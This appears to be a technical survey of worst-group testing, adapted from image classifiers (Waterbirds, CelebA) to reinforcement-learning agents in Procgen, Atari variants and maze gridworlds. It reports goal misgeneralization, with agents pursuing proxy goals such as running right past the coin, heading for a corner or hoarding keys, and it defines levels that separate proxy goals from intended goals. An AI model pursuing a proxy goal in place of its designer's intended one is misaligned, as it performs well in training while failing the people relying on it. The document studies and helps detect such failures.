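# Worst-variant evaluation of agents: applying worst-group testing to environments where a proxy goal and the intended goal diverge

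## Worst-group accuracy and what has to change for agents

Worst-variant evaluation tests an agent, a program that acts over many steps in an environment such as a maze or a video game. The tester divides the environment into variants, scores the agent in each one, and reports the lowest score instead of the average. This is meant to catch an agent that does well under ordinary conditions while following a goal its designer did not intend.

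The method adapts a test for classifiers, which are programs that sort images or texts into categories. A classifier can reach high accuracy by relying on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer without causing it. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the example of a program that tells cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them. Researchers call such a link between cue and answer a spurious correlation. To expose it, they group the test examples by both the correct label and the misleading attribute, so that images of cows on sand form one group. They then measure accuracy in each group, and the lowest figure is the worst-group accuracy.

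### The Waterbirds benchmark

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of open water or forest. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a model could label 95% of the training images correctly from the background alone.

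Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, which share out the 4,795 training images very unequally.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, in the usual way, by minimizing average loss (a measure of error) over the training images. On the test images it reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. Random guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%, so the network did little better than guessing in its worst group. A similar gap appeared in a set of celebrity portraits called CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the misleading attribute was gender. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group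 accuracy was 41.1%. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

None of this was visible in training accuracy, because the network classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, presumably by memorizing the rare ones. A worst-group score is therefore informative only on images the network has not seen. A test set with the same proportions as the training set would contain very few waterbirds on land, so Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set. They then computed the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. The 97.3% therefore estimates accuracy on images with the training set's mix of groups, and it differs from the fraction of test images the network classified correctly.

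Later methods raised these scores considerably. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, first train a network to give an object the same internal representation whatever background they paste it on. They reached 93.2% worst-group accuracy, and 92.7% even when the training set for the bird task contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. *$A^2$* (2026), which crops each image to the region a vision model attends to, reports 95.3%. Some of the remaining errors come from incorrect labels in the benchmark. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that three species labelled as waterbirds should be landbirds, and correcting the labels raised their method's score from 90.8% to 95.1%. General-purpose models can have the same problem with backgrounds. Roder and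 Schweighofer asked Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, to ignore the background, and it scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% in its worst group.

### Why the average misses the failure

Suppose a model is right on 98% of cases and always wrong on the other 2%. Its average accuracy is

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 0 = 0.98.$$

The model here scores 98% even though it fails completely on one kind of input. A model with a few scattered errors could get the same score. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data and the model's accuracy on that group is $a_g$, the average accuracy is $\sum_g p_g a_g$, so a change in one group's accuracy can never move the average by more than that group's share. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so a fall from 100% to 60% in that group alone would lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

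Sagawa and colleagues illustrate this with figures for three versions of the ordinarily trained network. They trained the first, described above, until it fitted the training set perfectly. They trained the second with a strong penalty on large weights, and stopped training the third after a single pass through the data.

| Version of the network | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
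|---|---|---|
| Trained to a perfect fit | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The averages differ by only 3.5 points, while the worst-group scores differ by more than 53. Someone who saw only the averages might well choose the third version because it takes little compute to train, and would get a model that is wrong on more than nine in ten images of one kind.

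The average also depends on the mix of cases. A classifier that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever it detected water would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. On the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, it would get exactly half right. Its worst-group accuracy would be zero on both sets. Published averages are also hard to compare because not all of them weight groups by their training shares. Roder and Schweighofer dropped that weighting because some of their experiments test on groups that do not occur in training.

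### The worst mixture is a single group

When the average depends on the mix of groups, it helps to know how bad it could get under any mix, since the designer rarely knows what proportions a model will meet in use. There are infinitely many possible mixes, but checking each group once is enough to find out.

Let $L_g$ be the model's average loss on group $g$, and let $q_1, \dots, q_m$ be the shares of the $m$ groups in some future mix. The shares are non-negative and add up to one. Then

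$$\max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g = \max_{g} L_g .$$

The left side is the worst average loss over all mixtures, and the right side is the loss on the single worst group. They are equal because the loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the group losses. That average cannot exceed the largest group loss, and it reaches it when all the weight is on the worst group, which is a permitted mixture. Sagawa and colleagues explain that the objective is linear in the shares, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible shares, and each corner puts all the weight on one group.

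If a classifier has error rates of 1%, 5%, 10% and 40% on four groups, its error rate on an even mix of them is 14%. The error rate rises as the fourth group's share grows, reaching a maximum of 40% when the mix contains only that group. Accuracy is then at its minimum of 60%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for every future mix of the listed groups, and it can be calculated without predicting which mix will occur.

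The guarantee covers only the listed groups. The uncertainty set, the collection of distributions over which one takes a worst case, here contains only mixtures of the four groups, each with its internal make-up unchanged. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when one group's make-up changes. They altered the CelebA task so that blond men never wore glasses in the training set but always did in the test set. The worst-group accuracy of Group DRO, a training method that lowers the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%. A group's accuracy is also an average, so it can hide poor performance on a smaller group within it, just as accuracy on the whole dataset can hide poor performance on a group.

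One option is to use a much larger uncertainty set, such as every distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues warn that this can produce overly pessimistic models, which sacrifice performance to guard against distributions that would never arise. They prefer to choose the groups using prior knowledge of the misleading cue. How well the method works depends mostly on this choice, for agents as much as for classifiers.

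### Agents, levels and goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the example of a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze, which is simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms.

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to what just happened. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A level is one fully specified instance of the environment: here, one maze with fixed walls, a fixed starting square and a fixed place for the cheese. An episode is one run through a level. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is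 the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t .$$

The mouse earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. Its return is near 1 if it reaches the cheese quickly, lower if it takes longer, and 0 if it never gets there. If the policy or the environment involves chance, the expected return is the average over repeated episodes.

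In this setting a goal is a reward function. The intended goal is the one the designer wants the agent to pursue, here a reward for reaching the cheese. A proxy goal is a different reward function that rewards much the same behaviour in most training levels. If the cheese sits in the top left corner in nearly all of the training mazes, a reward for reaching that corner is a proxy goal, because the same route earns both rewards in nearly every maze. The designer never wrote down the corner reward and the mouse never received it, but in training a mouse that has learned to run to the corner earns almost as much of the intended reward as one that has learned to find the cheese.

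The arithmetic is the same as for the classifier. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 98% of mazes, the mouse never comes across it on the way to the corner in the other 2%, and there is no discounting. The corner-running mouse then has an average return of 0.98, and a perfect mouse has 1. More generally, when returns lie between 0 and 1, levels that make up a share $\alpha$ of training can lower a policy's average return by at most $\alpha$. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy. If it stops within some margin of the best average return, and that margin is at least $\alpha$, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can pass as good enough, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues show.

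Goal misgeneralization, as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define it in *Goal Misgeneralization*, occurs when a model stays capable in new situations but behaves as though it were pursuing an unintended goal, even though the feedback it got in training was correct. Their main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and that trained alongside an expert bot which knew the order. When they turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered skilfully past every obstacle but followed the bot and collected repeated penalties, which is goal misgeneralization. The definition concerns only behaviour and does not require the agent to represent any goal internally.

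The parallel with Waterbirds is fairly close. A maze with the cheese in the corner is like a waterbird on water, since the cue and the truth agree, while a maze with the cheese elsewhere is like a waterbird on land, where they disagree. The counterpart of a group is a variant, a set of levels that share a chosen property, such as all mazes with the cheese away from the corner. As with groups, a fixed policy's expected return on a mix of variants is a weighted average of its expected returns on each, so its lowest expected return over all mixes is its expected return on the worst variant.

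### What the transfer has to replace

The Waterbirds test is also convenient in several ways that a maze is not, and each difference raises a question for anyone who wants to run the same test on an agent.

Every picture comes with a label that records the one right answer in advance. A maze usually has no such record for each square, because two routes may be equally short, a detour may do no harm, and the right action often depends on what has happened so far. In one of the grid worlds that Shah and colleagues built, the agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Going for a shield is correct while monsters are around but wastes time once they are gone. Testing agents therefore requires another way to decide when an agent has done the wrong thing.

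The misleading attribute is just as easy to find in Waterbirds, where it is the background, which takes two values and is plainly visible in the picture. In the mouse mazes, the position of the cheese matters only because someone suspects that the mouse is heading for the corner. A different suspicion would call for different mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also built mazes in which the cheese usually lies on a dish, so that the mouse might learn to look for dishes. In a third design, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have few keys and many chests, and a mouse that has learned to hoard keys does well until the proportions are reversed. The tester has to decide which property of a level to vary, and needs a way to know that the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behaviour in the resulting levels.

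An agent's actions also affect what it faces next, whereas a classifier's answer doesn't change the photograph. Shah and colleagues trained one apple-collecting agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps. With the monsters gone, this agent was in a situation it had hardly met in training, and it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A less skilled agent starting from the same level might have left some monsters alive and never reached the part of the test that exposes this behavior. Because two agents can start in the same place and face different problems, the tester has to decide what to hold fixed for the comparison to be fair.

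Returns are also harder to compare than accuracy because the best achievable return varies between levels. Accuracy has the same ceiling in every group, 100%, give or take a few wrong labels, so a low figure always means that the model could have done better. With a discount factor of 0.99, cheese that a perfect mouse can reach at step 10 is worth about 0.90, while cheese it can reach only at step 60 is worth about 0.55. Some of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for evaluation have no solution, so every policy scores 0 there. A tester who simply looked for the lowest return would pick those mazes and learn nothing about the mouse. Testers therefore need a way to compare scores between levels that accounts for the best achievable return in each.

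Finally, a classifier makes one prediction per example, which is either right or wrong, while an agent acts over many steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their mice over 512 steps in each of 256 mazes. A single total for all those steps does not distinguish a mouse that ran straight to the empty corner from one that kept bumping into a wall, though only the first is a case of goal misgeneralization. The same policy may also succeed on one run of a maze and fail on the next. The tester therefore has to decide what to record from each episode, and how many episodes to run before treating a low score as evidence about the agent.

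## What averages over levels hide: results from Procgen and Atari

Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games that OpenAI researchers built to measure how well an agent handles levels it has never seen. Its usual score is an average over levels. The first experiments on goal misgeneralization in trained agents also used Procgen games, so the same games show what such an average can detect and what it misses.

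### The Procgen protocol

A program builds each Procgen level from a number called a seed, which fixes the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, recommend training an agent on a limited set of levels and testing it on the full distribution, meaning levels from any seed. The training set has 500 levels in the hard setting and 200 in the easy one. The tester takes the agent's mean return $R$ over the test levels of a game and rescales it:

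$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are constants for that game, chosen so that the result nearly always falls between 0 and 1. Each game gets one such number, and the benchmark score is their mean. Later work has kept this protocol; for example, *Syllabus* (2024) trains agents on 200 easy seeds in each of 10 Procgen games and uses the same constants.

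The protocol detects memorization well. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and compared their returns on those levels with returns on new ones. Agents with small training sets did much better on their training levels, and in some games the gap closed only with about 10,000 training levels. In another experiment, the agents played levels in a fixed order. They became competent at the first several, but randomizing the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

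The mean is much less informative about where an agent fails. In CoinRun, the Procgen game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, the only reward is 10 points for the coin. A mean return of 8 therefore means that the agent got the coin in 80% of levels, but it doesn't show whether the other 20% have anything in common. The rescaling doesn't help, because it adjusts for differences between games, not for the large differences in difficulty between levels of the same game. The lowest score wouldn't reliably identify an agent's weaknesses either, because a few levels may be impossible, as with the mazes. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels are solvable but do not guarantee it.

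Scoring levels by type would be more useful, but you can't tell what is in a level from its seed. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, show a level from the easy setting that is harder than one from the hard setting. They rewrote the games to expose more than 200 settings, such as the number of lanes in Leaper, a game about crossing a road, and to report the values used in each episode. They did not supply a standard set of tests. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses their code to sort 300 Leaper levels into 81 groups, based on four properties with three grades each. It does this to order training levels from easy to hard, but a tester could score an agent on the same groups. The scores would be very noisy because each group would have fewer than four levels on average.

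Even a complete breakdown of scores by level would miss some proxy goals. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that CoinRun places the coin at the far right of every level. An agent that ignores the coin and runs skilfully to the right therefore gets full marks in every level, including the worst one. Testing on new seeds doesn't change this, because the same generator still puts the coin at the far right.

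### How the choice of training levels moves the average

Several studies vary how often the agent practises each training level. The best-known method, Prioritized Level Replay, tracks how badly the agent predicts its own return in each level and replays the levels with large errors more often. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that this raised average test returns on Procgen and narrowed the gap in performance between training and test levels.

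In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason by training agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and fitting a simple classifier to predict, from an agent's internal activity, which level it was in. The classifier was right 49% of the time for agents that practised all levels equally and 35% for agents trained with the prioritized method, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. An agent whose network distinguishes levels this well can learn a separate routine for each one. Across games, the amount of information about level identity had a correlation of 0.6 with the gap between training and test returns. Choosing levels to reduce that information lowered the classifier's accuracy to 19% and gave the smallest gap, but also the worst test scores.

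So a narrow gap isn't always good news. In 3 of the 16 games prioritizing levels did not improve test scores. In one of them, Miner, the gap shrank as Garcin and colleagues added training levels, but only because returns on the training levels fell. The agent was still doing well on the mix of levels that the method had selected for it. To measure this effect they subtract an ordinary average from a weighted one:

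$$\sum_{i} P(i)\, V_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} V_i$$

$V_i$ is the agent's expected return in level $i$, $P(i)$ is how often the method picks that level, and $L$ is the set of training levels. When both sums run over the same levels, any difference between them comes from the weights. The average for Waterbirds was misleading because it depended on the mix in the same way.

All of these studies take their Procgen test levels from the original generator, so they can show that an agent has learned to play unfamiliar levels, but not which goal it pursues in them.

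### Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) modified Procgen games so that some regularity held throughout training, then broke it in the test. Their agents normally trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, ten times as many levels as had been enough to close the gap in the earlier experiments, so memorization is unlikely to explain the results.

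| Task | Regularity in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is at the right end of the level | The coin is in a random reachable place | Ran to the right end and generally ignored the coin |
| Maze, first version | The cheese is in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze, second version | The target is a yellow diagonal line | The maze holds a red diagonal line and a yellow gem | Went to the yellow gem 89% of the time |
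| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the agent kept its skill at avoiding enemies and obstacles when the coin moved. Its behaviour was consistent with two goals, running to the right and running to the wall, because the coin in training always sat next to a wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested which goal fit better by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, which supports running to the right.

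The same network also estimates how much reward lies ahead. These estimates peaked when the agent was just short of the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent's actions and its reward estimates therefore followed two different proxies, neither of which was the coin. This is a reason for testers to score what the agent does, since they would have inferred the wrong proxy goal from its reward estimates.

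The maze with the yellow line tests whether the agent follows the target's colour or its shape. The agent could not rely on position, because the target appeared in random places during training. The 89% figure comes from 102 runs and excludes cases in which the only way to the gem led through the red line. Nothing in training indicated whether the target was "the yellow thing" or "the line", so the agent's choice counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the line.

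In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest takes one key. The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that show what it is carrying.

Average return is a poor measure of this behaviour. An agent that collects all the keys and then opens all the chests still gets the full undiscounted return, and the delay lowers only its discounted return. Langosco and colleagues report a much lower return in the test than in training, but the two numbers are hard to compare. Whichever is scarcer, keys or chests, limits how many chests an agent can open, so the best possible return may differ between the two sets of levels.

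They also tried to calculate whether a failure came from a wrong goal or a lack of skill. They generated several kinds of routes on a 20-by-20 grid, then compared whether each was better explained by a policy heading for a particular square or by a simple rule that reacts to what is directly ahead. Routes that led efficiently to the wrong square were rated goal-directed with probability 0.9999, the same as routes to the right square. For routes that wandered at random until they hit a memorized path, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and the routes were generated for the test rather than taken from trained agents.

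### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin that happens to be in its way, so CoinRun with the coin moved is a less reliable test of the agent's goal than it seems. The size of this effect is surprising.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the standard way, with the coin always at the right end, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. For comparison, they wrote a trivial policy that chooses at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, and it got the coin in 55.50% of levels. They think the trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also observed the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

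Without the comparison, 59% would suggest that the agent goes for the coin more often than not. Here an uninformed policy scores 55.50%, compared with 50% in Waterbirds. The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. Armstrong and colleagues wrote their paper to present their company's proprietary training method, and the agent they trained with it, which does turn back for coins, scored 71.70%.

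The "coin moved" variant mixes two kinds of level. In some, the route to the right end passes through the coin, so the same run satisfies both the intended goal and the proxy goal. The others are distinguishing levels, in which a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal. An agent that only runs right scores close to 100% on the first kind and close to 0% on the second, and a single figure for the whole variant averages the two.

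Langosco and colleagues dealt with this by working out how often an agent would touch the coin if it couldn't see it. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than one that ignored it would. Their rates differ considerably from those of Armstrong and colleagues, who say that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed the use of a different baseline. A figure for CoinRun with the coin moved therefore means little without its baseline.

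### A few altered levels in training

The behaviour in CoinRun was easy to change. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with a larger share of levels that had the coin in a random place. At a share of 2%, the agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and more randomization reduced the misses further.

Very little reward was at stake in those levels. If a policy that only runs right picks up 55.5% of randomly placed coins, then with 2% of levels altered it misses the coin in

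$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.555) \approx 0.009$$

of all training levels. Its average return would be about 9.91 out of 10, assuming it never fails for any other reason. Yet this small difference was enough for training to produce a different policy.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different kind of variation, letting the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. The resulting agent collected coins placed anywhere in the level. Varying the goal's position was less effective in the maze, where Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. Performance with the cheese in a random place improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The 2% figure therefore applies to CoinRun, and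 later gridworld experiments found different thresholds.

### Simplified Atari games

Moving a coin can also make a level harder, since the agent may have to go back or climb to reach it. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoid this problem by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, alters Atari games while they run by overwriting values in the console's memory. It offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. Some remove enemies or freeze moving obstacles, while others only change colours.

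The researchers tested agents trained on 17 original games with six common learning methods on one to four variations of each game, with no further training. They also recruited well over a hundred people online for 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes, then played one variation for another 15. The table gives scores for two of the learning methods, PPO and IMPALA, and for the human players.

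| Game and change | PPO, original → changed | IMPALA, original → changed | People, original → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts disabled | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, enemies removed | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, opponent stands still as the ball approaches the player | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
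| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Raw scores can mislead here, because a change to a game can also change what a random player would get. Delfosse and colleagues therefore subtract the random player's score $R$ from the agent's score $M$ in each version:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{changed}} - R_{\text{changed}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

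A random player loses at Pong by about 20.6 points in both versions. The PPO agent fell from 38.6 points above that level in the original to 5.6 in the variation, a drop of 85%, while people improved by about 55%. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the six methods, lost more than half its score in 10. In a variation of Asterix, however, its score rose from 3,543 to 240,218.

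Averaging over variations has the same problem as averaging over levels. The study includes four variations of Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. On the original game, IMPALA scores 33 and M-DQN, another of the six methods, scores 34.

| Freeway variation | M-DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| All cars black | 25 | 28 |
| All cars stopped at the edge | 40 | 11 |
| All cars stopped | 0.4 | 35 |
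| One random car stopped | 24 | 22 |
| Mean of the four | 22.3 | 24.0 |
| Worst of the four | 0.4 | 11 |

Both agents lose about a third of their score on average, but their separate scores on each variation show that they fail under different conditions. M-DQN almost never gets across when the cars are stopped, while IMPALA does better there than on the original game. IMPALA does poorly when the cars are stopped at the edge, the variation where M-DQN does best.

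### Why difficulty cannot explain a failure on an easier variant

An agent that does badly on a harder version of a game may have relied on something the change removed, or it may lack the skill the new version demands. We can't tell which from the score alone. Testing the agent on a version that demands less skill rules out the second explanation. For example, an agent that can get a chicken across a road full of moving cars can steer well enough to get it past parked ones.

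For this argument, the tester needs evidence that the variant is easier and that points are still available. Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo also removes the points for punching them, so some drop in score would be natural. Human results help because any score a person reaches is a lower bound on the best achievable score. Novices averaged 2,431 in the version of Kangaroo where PPO got 0.

People had an advantage in this comparison because they always played the variation last and could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. People's improvement shows that the variations are easy for a beginner with half an hour's practice, but it is weaker evidence that people adapt immediately. In two of the games, people did worse on the variation. Human scores fell from 269 to 242 in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player. In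 Ms. Pac-Man, people lost about 37% of their score above random play in the new maze, which Delfosse and colleagues tentatively attribute to fatigue or to routes learned in the old maze. PPO lost far more, 98%, but in these two games greater difficulty may still be part of the explanation.

Once difficulty is ruled out, a proxy goal is only one of several possible causes. Delfosse and colleagues describe the failures in general as misaligned behaviour, which is a stronger claim than the scores support. In Breakout, the ordinary PPO agent falls from 391 on the original to 4 with the red paddle and ball, but an agent that receives a map of where the objects are, instead of the coloured picture, scores 259 and 256. The PPO agent therefore probably fails because it doesn't recognize the objects. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the height of the ball, and earlier work by some of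 the same researchers found that agents use that paddle to judge where the ball is. The paddle is a misleading cue, like the background in Waterbirds, and an agent could depend on it while still pursuing the intended goal of returning the ball.

Kangaroo comes closest to showing agents that learned a wrong goal. The player is supposed to bring a mother kangaroo to her joey, and Delfosse and colleagues note that agents prioritize killing enemies over the rescue. But the game awards points for punching monkeys, so agents were rewarded for this behaviour throughout training. If the designer intended the goal to be the rescue, the reward is partly at fault, and the case is not goal misgeneralization, which by definition requires correct feedback during training.

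## Choosing the variants in which the two goals diverge

To test whether an agent pursues a particular proxy goal, a tester needs levels in which pursuing it leads to a poor result on the intended goal. Moving the coin in CoinRun does not guarantee this, because the coin can land on the route the agent would have taken anyway. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a definition that classifies each level separately, using only the rules of the environment and the two reward functions, so a tester can apply it before running any agent.

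### Distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels

Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy goal. For a policy $\pi$ and a level $\theta$, let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the policy's expected return in that level when $R$ supplies the reward, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ its expected return when $\tilde R$ does. A level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

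The left side is the set of policies optimal for the proxy goal in this level, and the right side is the set optimal for the intended goal. Every policy in the first set is also in the second, so an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in this level also gets the maximum score on the intended goal.

A level is $C$-distinguishing, for some constant $C \geq 0$, if there is a proxy-optimal policy $\pi$ that falls short of the best possible intended return by more than $C$:

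$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta) \;<\; \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C.$$

The constant $C$ sets how large a shortfall must be to make a level $C$-distinguishing. Every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing when $C = 0$, but some are neither when $C$ is larger. For example, if $C$ is 0.1 and the worst proxy-optimal policy earns 0.90 where 0.95 was possible, pursuing the proxy goal does some harm, but the shortfall of 0.05 is too small to make the level $C$-distinguishing.

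In the paper's full term, "possibly proxy $C$-distinguishing", the word "possibly" means that only one proxy-optimal policy has to do badly, and others may do well. Suppose a mouse heads for the corner of a maze in a version where touching the corner doesn't end the episode. Once the mouse has been there, the proxy goal offers no further reward, so the mouse can stay put or go on to fetch the cheese and do equally well on that goal. Suppose also that the cheese is 20 steps from the start, the corner is 16 steps from the start, and the two are 20 steps apart. Cheese collected on step $d$ is worth $\gamma^{d-1}$, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.999. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese earns 0.98, one that visits the corner first earns 0.97, and one that stays in the corner earns 0. The last two are both proxy-optimal, so a good score in this maze is weak evidence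 that the mouse has no interest in the corner. Levels in which every proxy-optimal policy does badly make a better test, though the definition doesn't require this.

Swapping the intended and proxy goals can also change whether a level is distinguishing. If walls block the cheese but not the corner, no policy can earn any reward for cheese, so all policies are equally good for the intended goal and the level is non-distinguishing. If the corner were the intended goal and the cheese the proxy, the same maze would be distinguishing, because standing still would be optimal for the proxy goal but would miss the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose an asymmetric definition because they wanted to know whether training in a level discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy goal at the expense of the intended one. The asymmetry also suits testers, because only failures on the intended goal count.

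### Three gridworlds, level by level

Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the definition to three simplified versions of the maze tasks that Langosco and colleagues built. In each, a mouse moves up, down, left or right on a 13-by-13 grid for at most 128 steps. A generator turns each square into a wall with a probability of 25% and doesn't check that the mouse can reach anything.

In Cheese in the Corner, the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. Collecting the cheese ends the episode. The cheese's position and the wall layout together give five cases.

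| Position of the cheese | What the mouse can reach | Which policies are proxy-optimal | Type of level |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | The corner | Those that take a shortest route to the corner, and so to the cheese | Non-distinguishing |
| In the corner | Not the corner | All of them, and all score 0 on both goals | Non-distinguishing |
| Elsewhere | The cheese, and the corner without touching the cheese | Those that take a shortest route to the corner, including ones that then stay there | Distinguishing |
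| Elsewhere | The cheese, but not the corner | All of them, including standing still | Distinguishing |
| Elsewhere | Not the cheese | It makes no difference, since all policies score 0 on the intended goal | Non-distinguishing |

Mazes with an unreachable corner satisfy the definition, but they make poor tests. A mouse that pursues the corner cannot reach it, so its score depends on what it happens to do instead. In some of these mazes the cheese blocks the only route to the corner, so a mouse heading for the corner runs into the cheese and gets a full score.

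The cheese is unreachable in about 18% of the mazes generated with it in the corner, where a couple of walls are enough to seal it off, and in about 7% of those with it placed at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify a maze as "distinguishing" by checking only whether the cheese is away from the corner, so even a perfect mouse would reach the cheese in only about 93% of their distinguishing test mazes.

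Cheese on a Dish replaces the corner with a dish that can be anywhere in the maze. Most training levels are non-distinguishing because the cheese lies on the dish. A level is distinguishing when the two are apart and the mouse can reach both. Reaching the dish ends the episode, just as reaching the cheese does, and this small rule change can make the test stronger. If the mouse can get to the dish without touching the cheese, every proxy-optimal policy takes a shortest route there and ends the episode without earning the intended reward. The word "possibly" therefore no longer matters in such a level.

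Because of the same rule, a tester can mistake a non-distinguishing level for a severe test. Suppose the cheese is at the far end of a corridor and the dish is halfway along. The mouse appears to have a choice between the two, but it can't get past the dish without ending the episode, so no agent can collect the cheese.

Whether a level is distinguishing does not depend on whether an agent will learn the proxy goal. The cheese and the dish play the same part in this game, apart from how the agent sees them. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the cheese on one grid and the dish on six to make the dish easier to notice. When they marked the dish on only one grid, agents were much less likely to pursue it, although the test levels were equally distinguishing in both cases.

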